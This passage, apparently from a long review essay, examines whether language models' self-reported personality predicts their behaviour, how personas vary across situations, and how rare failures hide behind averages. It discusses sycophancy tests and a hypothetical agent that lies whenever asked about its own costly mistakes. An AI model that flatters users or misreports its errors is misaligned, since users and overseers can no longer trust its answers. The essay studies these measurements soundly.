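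- In a word-association task, they matched names or other terms for two social groups with good and bad attributes, which gave a measure of social bias.
- In a test of honesty, they answered factual questions, stated how confident they were, and later reviewed that confidence. The researchers scored both how well confidence matched accuracy and how consistent it was on review.
- In a test of sycophancy, they answered a moral dilemma and then saw it again with a user's conflicting opinion. Changing the answer to match the user counted as sycophantic.

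Psychologists have linked these behaviours to traits in people, so Han and colleagues could predict the direction of most associations. About 24 per cent of the associations between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and only 52 per cent of those ran in the expected direction, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Larger models did somewhat better, but only the best, Qwen3 235B, was clearly above chance, matching the expected direction in 82 per cent of cases.

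Telling a model to be agreeable sharply raised its self-reported agreeableness but had little or no consistent effect on its sycophancy. Similarly, a prompt about self-regulation changed the model's questionnaire answers but not how it played the card game. The sycophancy result is weaker evidence of a gap between self-report and behavior than the card game result, because a kind adviser may still disagree with a user.

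However, the study's design made a relationship hard to find. Each model's figures come from comparing 27 runs of that model, which differed in temperature, system prompt and random draws. If a model were equally cautious in every run, small differences in its self-reports would be mostly noise and couldn't predict anything. To learn whether a cautious score identifies a cautious model, a researcher has to compare different models.

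### A questionnaire written for models

Contreras (2026) made that comparison in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. He also replaced the human items, some of which make little sense for a model (such as liking parties), with 300 items about things models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times. The answers fell into five groups, which he called responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity, and every scale had an alpha of at least .93.

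To measure behaviour, Contreras wrote 20 ordinary user prompts and collected five answers to each from every model. Three language models acted as judges and rated all 2,500 answers, and 151 people rated a subset of 300. Across models, the judges' average ratings correlated at .51 with people's, so the two sets of ratings reflected some of the same differences.

| Scale | Self-report and human ratings | Human ratings and judges' ratings |
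|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .59 |
| Deference | −.10 | .25 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | .63 |
| Boldness | .10 | .55 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .53 |
| Mean | .09 | .51 |

At a correlation of .09, a model in the upper half for self-report has about a 53 per cent chance of being in the upper half for rated behaviour. The 95 per cent interval for the mean correlation runs from −.07 to .18, and even the top of that range would raise the chance only to 56 per cent. People rated guardedness, a model's caution about ambiguous requests, more reliably than any other behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 scored far below the average model on self-reported guardedness but slightly above it in people's ratings.

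The results for single scales are much less certain. With 25 models, the interval for guardedness runs from −.49 to .16, and the one for verbosity from −.18 to .70. The human ratings were also so noisy that even a perfect self-report would have correlated with them at only .55 to .78. Neither problem is large enough to explain an average near zero.

Self-reports can predict behaviour weakly even in people. Fleeson and Gallagher found correlations of .42 to .56 between people's questionnaire scores and their averaged states. These are the better comparison for the models in one respect, because Contreras also averaged many ratings, a median of 37 per model. However, the people in Fleeson and Gallagher's studies rated their own behaviour, which probably raised the correlations. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) cites a 2020 review in which questionnaires and behavioural measures of the same quality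 correlated at only about 0 to .20. The models would look almost normal against those figures, but behavioural tests often rely on only a few acts.

The models' ranking also depended on the question format. Contreras wrote some items as scenarios with four possible responses, and their ranking of the models was unrelated to the ranking from direct statements about the same tendencies (average correlation −.07). A questionnaire can therefore give almost identical results each time it is used, even though another format ranks the models differently.

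### Probabilities of realistic answers

Song and colleagues tested self-reports without asking the models to write anything. They used 104 real questions, each with five possible answers. 681 people had rated how similar each answer was to their own thinking, and an answer counted as expressing a trait or value if people who scored high on that trait or value tended to identify with the answer. The researchers then calculated each answer's probability under eight open models by combining the probabilities of its tokens.

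For each model, they ranked the Big Five traits and the ten values by questionnaire scores and again by these probabilities. Long and short questionnaires produced similar rankings, with average correlations of .74 for values and .77 for traits. Questionnaire and probability rankings agreed much less, with correlations of about .3 for values and .11 to .26 for traits. In people, questionnaire scores did help predict which answers they identified with, so the two methods can be related.

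Part of the disagreement may come from the scoring. A long answer is less probable than a short one because each extra token multiplies its probability by a number below 1. Different questions also measure different traits, so one trait could rank low merely because its answers are long or unusual. The gap persisted when Song and colleagues scored the average probability per token, but that doesn't correct for differences between the questions. A rank correlation over only five traits is also very imprecise for any one model.

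Their test with assigned personas avoids some of these problems, because it compares each model with itself on the same answers. When the researchers told models to be, for example, young or right-wing, the models' answers to the longer values questionnaire changed much as values differ between real groups of people, with an average similarity of .60 on a scale from −1 to 1. The average similarity was −.03 for the models' probabilities of giving particular advice. The models could apparently report a group's values without becoming more likely to give the advice that such people prefer.

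### Asking about a specific act

"I see myself as someone who is cautious" is a vague basis for predicting how many cards a model will turn over. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared Big Five items with questions about the act itself, such as whether the model intended to turn cards over carefully in this game. These questions came from the theory of planned behaviour, according to which people's intentions follow from their attitudes, what they think others expect and how much control they feel they have. In people, intentions correlate with later behaviour at about .47, while correlations for broad traits rarely exceed .20.

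The researchers gave 11 models the same four kinds of task as in the 2025 study. They put the questions and the task in one conversation in some runs and in separate conversations in others.

| Task | Specific questions, same conversation | Specific questions, separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | .67 | .53 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 |
| Card game | .22 | .12 |
| Social bias | −.59 | −.66 |

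For honesty, sycophancy and the card game, specific questions asked in the same conversation predicted behaviour about as well as people's intentions predict what they do. The best Big Five traits reached only .06 or .07, so much of the earlier failure came from asking about broad traits.

But the questions predicted sycophancy mostly because answering them changed the models' behaviour. Models tended to adopt whatever policy the questions described, and the effect disappeared when the task took place in a new conversation. Between the same-conversation and new-conversation arrangements, self-reports on sycophancy correlated at .59, while behaviour correlated at −.02. A test that temporarily makes a model resist flattery therefore doesn't predict how it will treat a user who hasn't given it the test.

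Honesty is the better case for self-report, since most of the correlation remained in separate conversations. For social bias, models that stated a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes produced more stereotyped associations, and this relationship was just as reliable in separate conversations. Kocielnik and colleagues say this fits their theory, because people who try to suppress a bias sometimes show the same reversal. A reliable negative relationship can still help predict behavior, but only for someone who already knows that it is negative.

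Only Claude 4.5 Haiku and LLaMA 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive overall relationship between self-reports and behaviour across separate conversations. Assigning personas made self-reports more stable for most combinations of model and task, but it didn't restore the link with behaviour in any of the other nine models. These correlations come from repeated runs of each model, so they don't show whether the specific questions would rank different models correctly.

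The case for questionnaires is strongest for large models with assigned personalities. Contreras describes work on 18 models by Gregory Serapio-García and colleagues, in which the largest models' scores agreed with established measures at about .80 to .90. Telling a model to adopt a personality also changed the text it wrote in the expected direction. A questionnaire can therefore be a reasonable way to check whether a model has understood a persona prompt. For a default persona, the most promising questionnaires have balanced items about one specific behaviour and have already been tested against that behaviour in separate conversations.

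### Averaging or self-report

In Contreras's study, each score averaged 30 answers to each of at least ten items. This left little random noise, but the scores still barely predicted behaviour, so the main failure is in self-report. Averaging contributes to that failure when all the items are forward-keyed, because it preserves the habit of agreeing while removing the noise that might have made a researcher doubt the score.

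An averaged state is calculated from what the model did. A researcher who scores honesty in ordinary conversations doesn't ask the model to choose a number or describe itself, so a habit of agreeing or a flattering self-description can't directly raise the score. A model might still recognise an artificial test, and the score depends on which situations the researcher samples.

Using a language model as the judge can also bring back some of the same bias. In Contreras's study, self-reported responsiveness correlated at .53 with ratings by language-model judges, but at only .18 with people's ratings. The difference remained after he controlled for length and formatting, although with 25 models the evidence for it is modest. A shared notion of what a helpful assistant sounds like may shape both language models' self-reports and their ratings of other models. Researchers who check a questionnaire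 only against such judges could conclude that it works when people's ratings would not support that conclusion.

In direct comparisons, observed behaviour is still a better guide than a model's own account. In *AgentHabit*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) observed 18 models on 86 everyday tasks and recorded habits such as when a model asks the user a question. The models' own accounts matched their most common behaviour on only about half of 23 such habits. That may be better than guessing, since each habit had several possible values, but it is too inaccurate to replace observation. A model's behavioural profile remained recognisable when the researchers built it from entirely different tasks.

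## How a model's behaviour varies across situations

A model may be warm to one user and curt to the next because of its own way of reacting, because any model would react like that, or by chance. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to score the model's behaviour in several situations, repeat each situation to measure chance variation, and compare the model with others.

### One personality prompt in four conversations

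Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026), in *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, tested whether the same personality prompt leads to the same behaviour in different conversations. They told a language model to be high or low in one Big Five trait, using adjectives such as "outgoing" and "talkative" or "reserved" and "quiet". This gave ten personas. Each persona then talked to an agent with no assigned personality in four settings:

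- In an ice-breaker, the persona answered three casual questions, such as what it likes to do in its free time.
- In a dispute, it played a buyer who wanted a refund from a seller who wanted a bad review taken down.
- In a museum task, the two agents started with opposite rankings of five artworks and had to agree on which to rescue first from a fire.
- In a supportive conversation, the other agent described something upsetting, such as failing an exam again.

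Han and colleagues counted certain kinds of words, ran a program that predicts personality from text, and had a language model rate each conversation on the Big Five. In the dispute and the museum task, they also recorded whether the agents reached agreement and how far the persona moved from its opening position. The study therefore samples behaviour, but only the behaviour of prompted personas.

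The language-model judge's ratings of high and low personas differed most in the ice-breaker and the museum task, and less in the other two settings. Using whole trait theory, Han and colleagues interpret this variation as the personas adapting to the goals of each conversation, as people do, rather than as randomness.

The agreement rates are a useful check on this reading.

| Trait in the prompt | Dispute, high | Dispute, low | Museum, high | Museum, low |
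|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0% | 0% | 90% | 50% |
| Conscientiousness | 10% | 0% | 50% | 60% |
| Extraversion | 10% | 20% | 80% | 40% |
| Agreeableness | 20% | 0% | 90% | 70% |
| Neuroticism | 0% | 10% | 90% | 30% |

The paper doesn't name the model or give the number of conversations, but every rate is a multiple of 10 per cent, which suggests ten conversations per persona in each setting. If so, the setting had a real effect, because the personas agreed in about 7 of 100 disputes and 65 of 100 museum conversations. But an agent with no personality prompt would probably also reach agreement less often on a refund than on a ranking.

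Evidence that the personas reacted differently from one another is much weaker. With ten conversations each, the gap between 90 and 70 per cent for agreeableness comes from two conversations. Even the widest gap, for neuroticism, would arise by chance about 2 per cent of the time, and the museum task alone offered five chances to find one. It is also odd that the anxious personas agreed more often. In the word counts, the personas labelled high in neuroticism used fewer negative words than those labelled low, so the labels may be swapped in some of the results.

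Han and colleagues don't report how much scores vary when a persona repeats the same task, which they would need to know to rule out random variation. They also told the judge what the setting was, so some of the differences between settings may come from the judge. The word counts hardly changed across settings. Agreeable personas scored 10.3 or 10.4 for positive emotion words in all four, which is surprising if they were adapting their language to a heated dispute.

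The concessions are better evidence of consistency than of adaptation. Agreeable buyers gave up more than 40 per cent of the refund by the end of the dispute, while disagreeable ones gave up less than 10 per cent for most of it. For the museum task, the researchers added up how many places each artwork had moved from the persona's first ranking, so a complete reversal of the five artworks would score 12. Agreeable personas reached 6 or 7, about halfway to their partner's ranking, and disagreeable ones stayed below 3. The same prompt therefore seems to have produced a similar tendency in both competitive and cooperative settings.

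### Questionnaire answers after a described divorce

*PTCBENCH* gave a Big Five questionnaire to four models and to two agent systems, AutoGen and CAMEL, that run on GPT-4o-mini. The models then retook it after reading that they were in one of twelve situations: six places, such as a bar or a workplace, and six life events, such as a marriage or the loss of a job. The data set contains 39,240 trait records but no sampled conversations.

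GPT-4o-mini changed its answers most after bad news. When the prompt described a divorce, its extraversion score fell by 10.3 points and its neuroticism score rose by 11.6, on scales with a maximum of 60. The 95 per cent intervals for these changes are −3.0 to −0.4 standard deviations for extraversion and 0.7 to 3.9 for neuroticism. Changes this large are unlikely to be resampling noise.

The researchers measured noise by running each assessment three times, and they averaged the results. However, they re-ran any assessment whose three runs agreed too little, which makes the models look steadier than they are. A single run by GPT-4o-mini had a reliability of only .67 under neutral conditions and .64 with a described situation.

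The models may not have been reacting to the divorce itself. In the prompt, the researchers told them to immerse themselves in the situation, suggested that it might influence their answers, and showed them some of their earlier scores and answers. A model that follows instructions well might change its answers because of this prompt alone. The researchers also conclude that models overreact, because their scores often moved ten times as far as people's. But the human figures come from studies that compared people before and after real events to measure lasting change, whereas the models were playing someone in the middle of an event.

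The researchers also assigned GPT-4o-mini different levels of each trait. A divorce lowered neuroticism by 2.7 points when the assigned level was high and raised it by 6.2 when it was low. They infer that the assigned personality controls how traits respond to stress. The limits of the scale could explain much of this difference. The high persona already averaged 55 out of 60 and the low one 13.5, close to the minimum of 12, so the scores had little room to move further towards the extremes.

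The results for the other models are hard to use because the paper's numbers conflict. In the text, Claude Sonnet 4's conscientiousness falls by more than 12 points after a divorce, but in the detailed results it rises by 0.13 standard deviations. For extraversion, Claude's changes are about 1.5 times the human figure for each of the six life events, and GPT-OSS-120b's are about 1.9 times. Separate measurements would almost never line up like this, so these may not be independent. For places, the text reports rises of up to 10 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash, but in the detailed results every model's change is smaller than its standard error.

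*PTCBENCH* also includes one performance test, in which GPT-OSS-120b solved reasoning problems under the described circumstances. According to the discussion, accuracy often fell after a divorce or job loss, but according to the summary of the same results, stress tends to improve reasoning. Neither version would be evidence about character, because a model can reason badly without becoming less kind or honest.

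### Simulated people

Other researchers vary the situation because they want language models to stand in for real people, so that a company can test a survey or a city can test the wording of a flood alert before anyone receives it. Each simulated person has a persona, usually a written profile of their demographics, traits and attitudes. In *Personas Are Not People*, Harry and Feng (2026) argue that these profiles leave out something important about how people behave.

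Simulating a person is a different problem from measuring a model's own character. A simulation of Maya succeeds if it does what the real Maya would do, so it needs data on her. A model's default persona has no original to match. If it behaves the same way in every situation, that consistency is part of its character and may be what its developer wants, although it would make the model a poor simulation of a person.

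Harry and Feng write behaviour as

behaviour = f(stable attributes, active identity, situation) + noise.

Some researchers think current personas lack an active identity. They take the idea from identity economics, which holds that people belong to several social categories, such as employee and parent, and follow the norms of whichever one the situation brings to mind. So someone may be formal at work and joke at dinner.

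To isolate how one person reacts to one situation, they calculate

residual = score − person's average − situation's average + overall average.

Greta rates her warmth at 6 with superiors and 2 with subordinates, and Samir does the reverse. Every average in the formula is 4, so Greta's residual is 6 − 4 − 4 + 4, or +2, with superiors and −2 with subordinates. A person's residuals are their if-then profile after subtracting their general level and the pattern common to everyone.

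Harry and Feng then divide each residual into two parts. If ambitious managers in general have a residual of +1.5 with superiors, then 1.5 of Greta's 2 points are typical of her type. The remaining 0.5 is specific to Greta, and they claim a fixed persona can't reproduce this part.

### The argument against fixed personas

A fixed persona gives the model the same profile of Greta in every situation. The model's answer then depends on that profile, on the situation and on random draws. The random draws contain no information about the real Greta. Simulated Greta's reactions can therefore match the real Greta's extra 0.5 only if the profile or the situation contains some information about it. Harry and Feng assume that neither does:

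- Whoever wrote the persona knew nothing about Greta's specific reactions beyond what her demographics and her usual identities imply.
- The situations in which researchers observe Greta reveal nothing further about those reactions either.

With a few technical conditions about independence, it follows that the covariance between the simulated reactions and the person-specific part of the real reactions is exactly zero. A longer profile or a larger model does not change this as long as the assumptions hold.

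The second assumption is safest when researchers assign situations at random. It is doubtful when people choose their own situations, because someone who becomes unusually lively at parties will probably go to more of them. Harry and Feng accept that the first assumption can also fail if the writer has seen how the person behaves in several situations. A profile that describes Greta as warm to superiors and cold to subordinates never changes, but it contains her if-then profile, so the proof doesn't apply to it.

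They also calculate what happens when some information leaks through:

|covariance| ≤ 4M²√((ε₁ + ε₂) / 2)

M is the largest value that either the simulated or the real reaction can take. The terms ε₁ and ε₂ measure how much information about Greta's specific reactions leaks through the persona and the situation. A nat is a unit of information, and the result of a fair coin toss contains about 0.69 nats.

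Harry and Feng conclude that a small leak allows only a small correlation, but the formula doesn't establish that for leaks of a realistic size. If M is 2 and the leaks add up to 0.02 nats, about 3 per cent of the information in a coin toss, the limit is 16 × 0.1, or 1.6. The covariance of two quantities that always lie between −2 and 2 can't exceed 4, so even this tiny leak would allow a substantial correlation.

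Their proposed alternative adds a step that selects an identity for each situation, such as "parent" or "medical sceptic", which the model then acts out. They argue that this design can represent a person-specific response because the prompt now changes with the situation. But the selection step uses only the person's stored attributes and the situation. If the stored attributes contain nothing about how Greta in particular reacts, the same proof applies to the new design. A simulation needs observations of the person in several situations, and a fixed profile can store those as well as a changing one.

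### Tests on Reddit users and an advertisement

Harry and Feng tested both designs with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. Their first test used the Reddit users in the Chameleon data set, with three forums for each user. For each user and forum, the model received one of three kinds of prompt. The first contained five sentences about the user's values, motivation and attitude to risk. The second added the name of the forum, and the third added the forum and a selected identity. The model then rated how it was "coming across right now" on traits such as extraversion and agreeableness. It wrote no posts, so this test also repeats a questionnaire.

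| | Average share of variance between persons | Average correlation with person-specific reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Real users' posts | .013 | – |
| Fixed persona | .909 | .026 |
| Fixed persona and forum name | .799 | .025 |
| Selected identity | .285 | .004 |

The fixed personas varied far less than the real posts did. This was inevitable for the first prompt, because it didn't tell the model which forum it was writing for. The model received the same text three times, so the remaining 9 per cent of the variance is resampling noise. The second row of simulated results is more informative, because there the model was told the forum. Its answers still depended mostly on the persona.

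The average for selected identities was .285, but values for individual traits ranged from .585 for conscientiousness to −.248 for neuroticism. A negative value means one simulated person's answers in different forums were less alike than answers from different people. The design therefore made some traits too steady and neuroticism too changeable.

The .013 for real users is also surprising because earlier work on the same data found about .26. Harry and Feng corrected for the noise in averages of only three posts, which probably explains the difference. Averages of three unrelated scores still have a third of the variance of single scores. A researcher who treats that variance as real differences between people will get a share of (1/3) / (1/3 + 1), or .25, even if the users have no stable traits.

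Almost all the apparent trait in Chameleon was therefore probably noise. A share of .013, or about 1 per cent, is far below what experience-sampling studies find, which suggests that the text-analysis program detects little of the users' personalities. The comparison also uses two different measures, the program's scores for real posts and the model's ratings of itself. The fixed personas were surely steadier than people are, but a good simulation shouldn't aim for a share as low as Chameleon's either.

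No system recovered a person-specific signal, but the test could reliably detect only correlations of about .04 or more. Each real reaction also came from a single post and was noisy, so even a perfect simulation would have scored well below 1. The proof predicts near-zero correlations for fixed personas, but they would also be likely if the posts contained too little information to test this prediction.

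The second test used a published survey of 829 Black adults in the United States. Each person saw one of four advertisements for a clinical trial, then rated its appeal and their willingness to take part and to recommend it. Relative to an advertisement about contributing to science, one about lowering blood pressure did worse among people who trusted or distrusted the healthcare system than among those who felt neutral. This was true for both groups on all three ratings, making six comparisons in total.

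With 6,632 simulated people, the fixed persona matched the direction of five of the six results. With one added sentence about the advertisement's theme, it matched none. Selected identities matched two, while guessing would match three on average.

The reversal appears in the ratings of appeal. With the plain persona, moving from neutral to trusting raised the blood-pressure advertisement from 3.08 to 3.92 and the science one from 3.09 to 4.05. The blood-pressure rise was smaller by 0.12, as in the real survey. The added sentence raised the neutral rating of the science advertisement to 3.49, and the rises became 0.78 for blood pressure and 0.61 for science, so the blood-pressure rise was now larger by 0.17. A pattern this small can depend on how the prompt describes the situation, and a tester who uses only one wording would miss that.

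Claude followed the identities it was given. By chance, 479 simulated people answered at least once as a medical sceptic and at least once under another identity. They rated the advertisement's appeal 1.76 points lower on a five-point scale when answering as the sceptic. But choosing the right identity for a particular person is still an unsolved problem.

### Drift during a conversation

A persona can also change while its instructions stay the same, which researchers call persona drift. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues studied long conversations in which the judges' ratings showed this drift but the models' questionnaire answers hardly did, so a questionnaire can miss it. Consistency may also depend on the type of task. Han and colleagues cite work by Manon Reusens and co-authors in which assigned personas were more consistent in structured tasks than in open-ended conversation.

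These results concern personas assigned by a prompt. Drift from the default persona is harder to identify because conversations change topic as they get longer, and a model that is playful about recipes and grave about a bereavement hasn't necessarily drifted. To control for topic, a tester can send the same message at different points. Suppose "My manager took credit for my work" opens 100 conversations, follows 40 turns about cooking in another 100, and follows 40 turns of insults in a third 100. If the model's average warmth is 5.6, 5.6 and 4.7 respectively, the insults reduced its warmth but length alone did not. With a standard deviation of 0.9 in each group, each average has a standard error of 0.09, so chance can't explain the fall.

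A drop in warmth straight after insults could still be an ordinary if-then reaction. If the model stayed cold after the user had apologised and been polite for ten turns, that would be better evidence of drift.

### Values in 308,210 conversations

A company that runs a model can sample the situations its users bring, while experimenters have to invent theirs. For *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic took a random sample of 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025, 91 per cent of them with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They kept the 308,210 in which the answers called for interpretation and not just facts.

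Huang and colleagues define a value as any consideration about what is good or desirable that appears to influence an answer. If a user complains that their job doesn't suit them and Claude suggests ways to reshape it, the answer expresses "personal agency". Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the labelling, so a model was mostly judging its own answers. Human reviewers found that the labels represented the conversations accurately 98.8 per cent of the time.

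The labels included 3,307 different values. The most common were helpfulness (23.4 per cent of conversations), professionalism (22.9 per cent) and transparency (17.4 per cent). Three quarters of the values appeared in fewer than about 125 conversations each.

These figures are rates, and they don't give a mean or spread for any trait. Random variation hardly affects them, since the standard error of the 23.4 per cent rate is below 0.1 points. But a rate of 17.4 per cent for transparency doesn't show how transparent Claude was. It may have been opaque in the other conversations, or the issue may not have come up.

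Huang and colleagues also report results by situation. They compare how often a value occurs in a task with how often it would occur if values and tasks were unrelated. If O is the observed number, E the expected number, and p and q are the proportions of all the data that involve the value and the task, the measure is

(O − E) / √(E(1 − p)(1 − q)).

Suppose 5 per cent of 10,000 conversations concern relationships and 2 per cent express "healthy boundaries". If the two were unrelated, we would expect 10 conversations with both. If there are 40, the measure is 30 / √(10 × .98 × .95), or about 9.8, far more than chance would produce.

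In the actual data, "historical accuracy" scored 24.55 for questions about controversial historical events, and "creative collaboration" scored 20.73 for writing science fiction. Huang and colleagues call the first association stronger, but the score also grows with the amount of data. In the invented example, the same proportions would score about 31 with 100,000 conversations. A high score is strong evidence that an association exists, but the rate within each task would be a better guide to its size.

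These associations also don't separate Claude's character from the situation. Almost any assistant would mention boundaries when giving relationship advice. At the summer camp, observers could compare each child with other children in the same situation. Huang and colleagues repeated their analysis for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus, but those models had different conversations with different users. A developer would have to give several models the same sample of situations to find what is distinctive about one of them.

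Claude's responses to users' values come closest to an if-then profile. Claude usually supported those values, and often repeated one, such as authenticity, back to the user. When people asked about relationships or their own wellbeing, it was more likely to acknowledge the concern and suggest another way of seeing it. If a user favoured deception, it tended to bring up honesty. It resisted strongly in 3.0 per cent of conversations, typically when the request was likely to break Anthropic's usage rules.

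### A profile of one assistant

A developer could report a mean, a spread and an if-then profile together, as in this invented example. The developer samples 100 conversations of each of four kinds and asks people to rate the warmth of one of an assistant's answers in each conversation on a scale from 1 to 7. The developer also gives the same conversations to several other models. When the ratings are weighted by how often each situation occurs in actual use, the assistant's mean warmth is 4.8 and its standard deviation is 1.1.

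| If the user | Share of conversations | Then mean warmth is | Standard deviation | Mean of other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| asks a practical question | 50% | 5.0 | 0.5 | 4.8 |
| shares bad news | 20% | 6.0 | 0.5 | 5.8 |
| asks for criticism of their work | 20% | 4.0 | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| is hostile | 10% | 3.0 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

This assistant's mean warmth is 4.8, the same as the other models', so the mean doesn't distinguish it from them. The standard deviation shows that its warmth varies, but not in which situations it is higher or lower. Differences between the four situations account for 63 per cent of the variance (0.76 of 1.21), and differences between answers in the same situation account for the rest.

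Only the table shows that the assistant is unusually cold to hostile users and less predictable with them. Its mean with them, over 100 answers, is 3.0 with a standard error of 0.15, so sampling noise does not explain the 1.5-point gap from other models. A company could also use the table to forecast the mean for a different mix of users. The mean would be 4.2 on a complaints line where 40 per cent of users are hostile and the other three situations keep their relative proportions.

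## Rare acts and the claim of good character

People still call a friend warm after she has been curt once or twice, but they are stricter about honesty. An accountant who deals honestly with her clients for 51 weeks of the year and steals from one of them in the remaining week has a high average for honesty, but people wouldn't call her honest. Calling someone honest is a claim about their worst acts as well as their typical ones. Doris used this point against the psychologists who defended traits by averaging.

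### Doris's case against broad virtues

Doris takes compassion as his test case in *Moral Character, Moral Behavior*, another chapter of his 2002 book. He defines it as a stable and consistent disposition to do good to others. Failing to help when help is appropriate and requires little sacrifice is evidence that a person lacks the trait. He argues that such failures are common and that trivial features of the situation often cause them. These features wouldn't matter so much if most people had a robust trait of compassion, so he concludes that most people don't have one.

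One of his examples is a 1972 experiment by Isen and Levin, who planted dimes in the coin returns of phone booths in a shopping plaza for some callers to find. As each caller left the booth, an assistant dropped a folder of papers in their path. Of the 16 callers who found a dime, 14 helped, compared with 1 of the 25 who didn't find one. In another experiment, by Latané and Darley, smoke came through a vent while students filled in forms. Of the students who were alone, 75 per cent reported it within four minutes. When two other people in the room ignored the smoke, only 1 student in 10 did.

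These experiments compare groups, as the Good Samaritan study did, but we can also infer something about individuals from a gap this wide. If chance decided who found a dime, the two groups of callers should have been alike. About 88 per cent of those who found a dime helped, compared with 4 per cent of those who didn't, so at least 83 per cent of callers must be people who would help after finding a dime but not otherwise. However, an effect this large from only 41 callers needs replication before anyone relies on it.

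Doris claims that helping depends heavily on the situation, not that people are callous. He points out that strangers often help in staged emergencies, sometimes at rates close to 100 per cent. He also rejects the reply that virtue is too rare to expect of ordinary shoppers, because picking up papers takes no heroism and people who don't do it fall short of a modest standard.

### Averages and heinous acts

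A defender of averages can answer that one dropped folder can't show what someone's character is like, just as one test question can't show how good they are at maths. Doris accepts this for maths but thinks it fails for virtue, because people care about particular occasions. Parents who hire a babysitter want to know that nothing terrible will happen on Tuesday night, and a high average over the past year doesn't guarantee that.

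In *Challenging Doris' Attack on Aggregation*, Fleeson and Jayawickreme (2017) address the objection that a high average doesn't make anyone virtuous, because virtue is incompatible with heinous acts and people with high averages might commit them. They agree that virtue rules out heinous acts, but deny that people with high averages commit them.

Fleeson and Jayawickreme's evidence is a simulation of 10,000 people who each perform 25,000 acts, 250 million in all. Each act's level of compassion correlates at only .20 with the person's average, and the acts follow a bell curve. They labelled the 21 worst acts heinous. People in the lower half of the range of averages committed 18 of them, and the 3,531 people moderately above the middle committed three. The 1,307 people they called virtuous, whose averages were roughly one to two standard deviations above the middle, committed none, and neither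 did the "morally exceptional" people above them.

This result partly reflects how few heinous acts there were. Even if the 21 acts had been unrelated to people's averages, the top 15 per cent would have committed only about three. A better measure, under the same assumptions, is how much a person's average changes the risk. Someone whose average is 1.5 standard deviations below the middle is about 2.6 times as likely as someone 1.5 above it to do something at least mildly unkind (one standard deviation or more below the typical act), and about 30 times as likely to do something heinous. A small shift in the centre of a bell curve makes the largest proportional difference far out in the tail, so Fleeson and Jayawickreme are right that a weak correlation can be informative about extreme acts.

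But the simulation assumes the bell curve, so it can't provide evidence for it. A clerk who embezzles once may have met the one situation in which he is reliably dishonest, a large account that nobody checks, rather than reached the far end of a range that starts with small discourtesies. Fleeson and Jayawickreme note that their simulation leaves out stable reactions to situations, and they expect these to make heinous acts even rarer among virtuous people. That is true if the reactions are good ones, but an if-then profile can also include a reaction like the clerk's theft.

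### What a virtue rules out

The dispute is over whether a virtue requires only a high average or also a limit on failures. If a high average is enough, some people clearly have virtues, because averages differ between people and are stable over time. *Experience sampling, compassion, and eudaimonia* traces a stricter tradition to Augustine and Aquinas. In that tradition, the mark of virtue is compassion that stays high over time and across situations. A person could have a high average and still not meet that standard.

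Fleeson and Jayawickreme accept, for the sake of argument, that some acts disqualify a person from having good character, but they limit these to heinous acts. They say that a compassionate person needn't volunteer for every task and that ordinary lapses don't disqualify anyone. Doris's experiments are about roughly this kind of minor lapse, so a reply about murder and abuse doesn't answer his argument from the dropped papers. An answer would have to show that walking past the papers is compatible with compassion, which depends on what "compassion" means and can't be settled by any simulation.

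The philosopher Christian Miller accepts a demanding standard and concludes that most people have neither virtues nor vices. *In Defense of Ordinary Moral Character Judgment* lists his 2013 book among the detailed, empirically grounded accounts of global character traits. He thinks most people have mixed traits, which are lasting dispositions with both good and bad sides. Neither "honest" nor "dishonest" accurately describes the many people who will cheat a little if they expect to get away with it, but who cheat less than they could because they also want to think of themselves as honest.

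Miller therefore agrees with Doris that broad virtues are rare, but disagrees that broad traits are rare. The same mixture of motives can affect how someone behaves in an exam, on a tax return and in a card game. His view also gives a more specific prediction than a word like "honest" would, namely that a typical person's failures will be small and occur mostly where nobody is checking.

### Moral behaviour from day to day

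Wagner and Gander's diary study provides some evidence on how much moral behaviour varies within a person. Participants rated each day how often they had shown each of 24 character strengths, from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("all the time"). Honesty and kindness varied less within persons than the average strength did, while leadership and teamwork varied more. Wagner and Gander also cite studies by Meindl and colleagues and by Prentice and colleagues that measured momentary honesty, fairness, compassion and moral courage. In those studies, people who behaved relatively well on one occasion tended to do so on others.

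This supports the view that people differ reliably in their moral behaviour, but it provides little evidence about limits on failure. A participant who told one serious lie and was truthful for the rest of the day could reasonably enter a 6 for honesty. One who wanted to hide the lie could enter a 7. Participants also completed only 12 diary days each on average, and even a truthful record of 12 days without a lapse is compatible with lapses on one day in five. Hartshorne and May's hidden tests of cheating didn't depend on self-report, but they gave each child only a limited number of temptations.

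### Two agents with a mean of 6.0

Language models have enough conversations for a tester to look for rare failures directly. Suppose that people rate the honesty of two AI agents from 1 to 7 in 1,000 conversations each. Agent A scores 6.0 every time. Agent B scores 6.1 in 980 conversations and 1.1 in the other 20. B's mean is

(980 × 6.1 + 20 × 1.1) / 1,000 = (5,978 + 22) / 1,000 = 6.0.

A and B have the same mean, and B's median is slightly higher. B's standard deviation of 0.7 wouldn't seem alarming. On a bell curve with that mean and standard deviation, a score of 1.1 would be seven standard deviations below the mean and would practically never occur, but B gets that score in one conversation out of fifty. If B handled a million conversations a day, about 20,000 of them would contain a seriously dishonest answer.

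B's skewness of −6.9 and kurtosis of 48 would be a warning sign, but only if the sample included some of the failures. In a test of ten conversations, B has an 82 per cent chance of showing no failures and looking slightly more honest than A. A developer who wants to support a claim of honesty should therefore report how often scores fall below some limit, such as 2, as well as the mean. Choosing the limit is a moral judgement, like the one on which Doris disagrees with Fleeson and Jayawickreme.

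The circumstances in which B fails also matter. If the 20 failures are the only 20 conversations in which a user asked whether B had made a costly mistake, then B lies every time in that situation, and a tester could discover this with a few well-chosen prompts. If the failures are scattered at random, a tester would need a large sample to find them.

### How many clean trials are enough?

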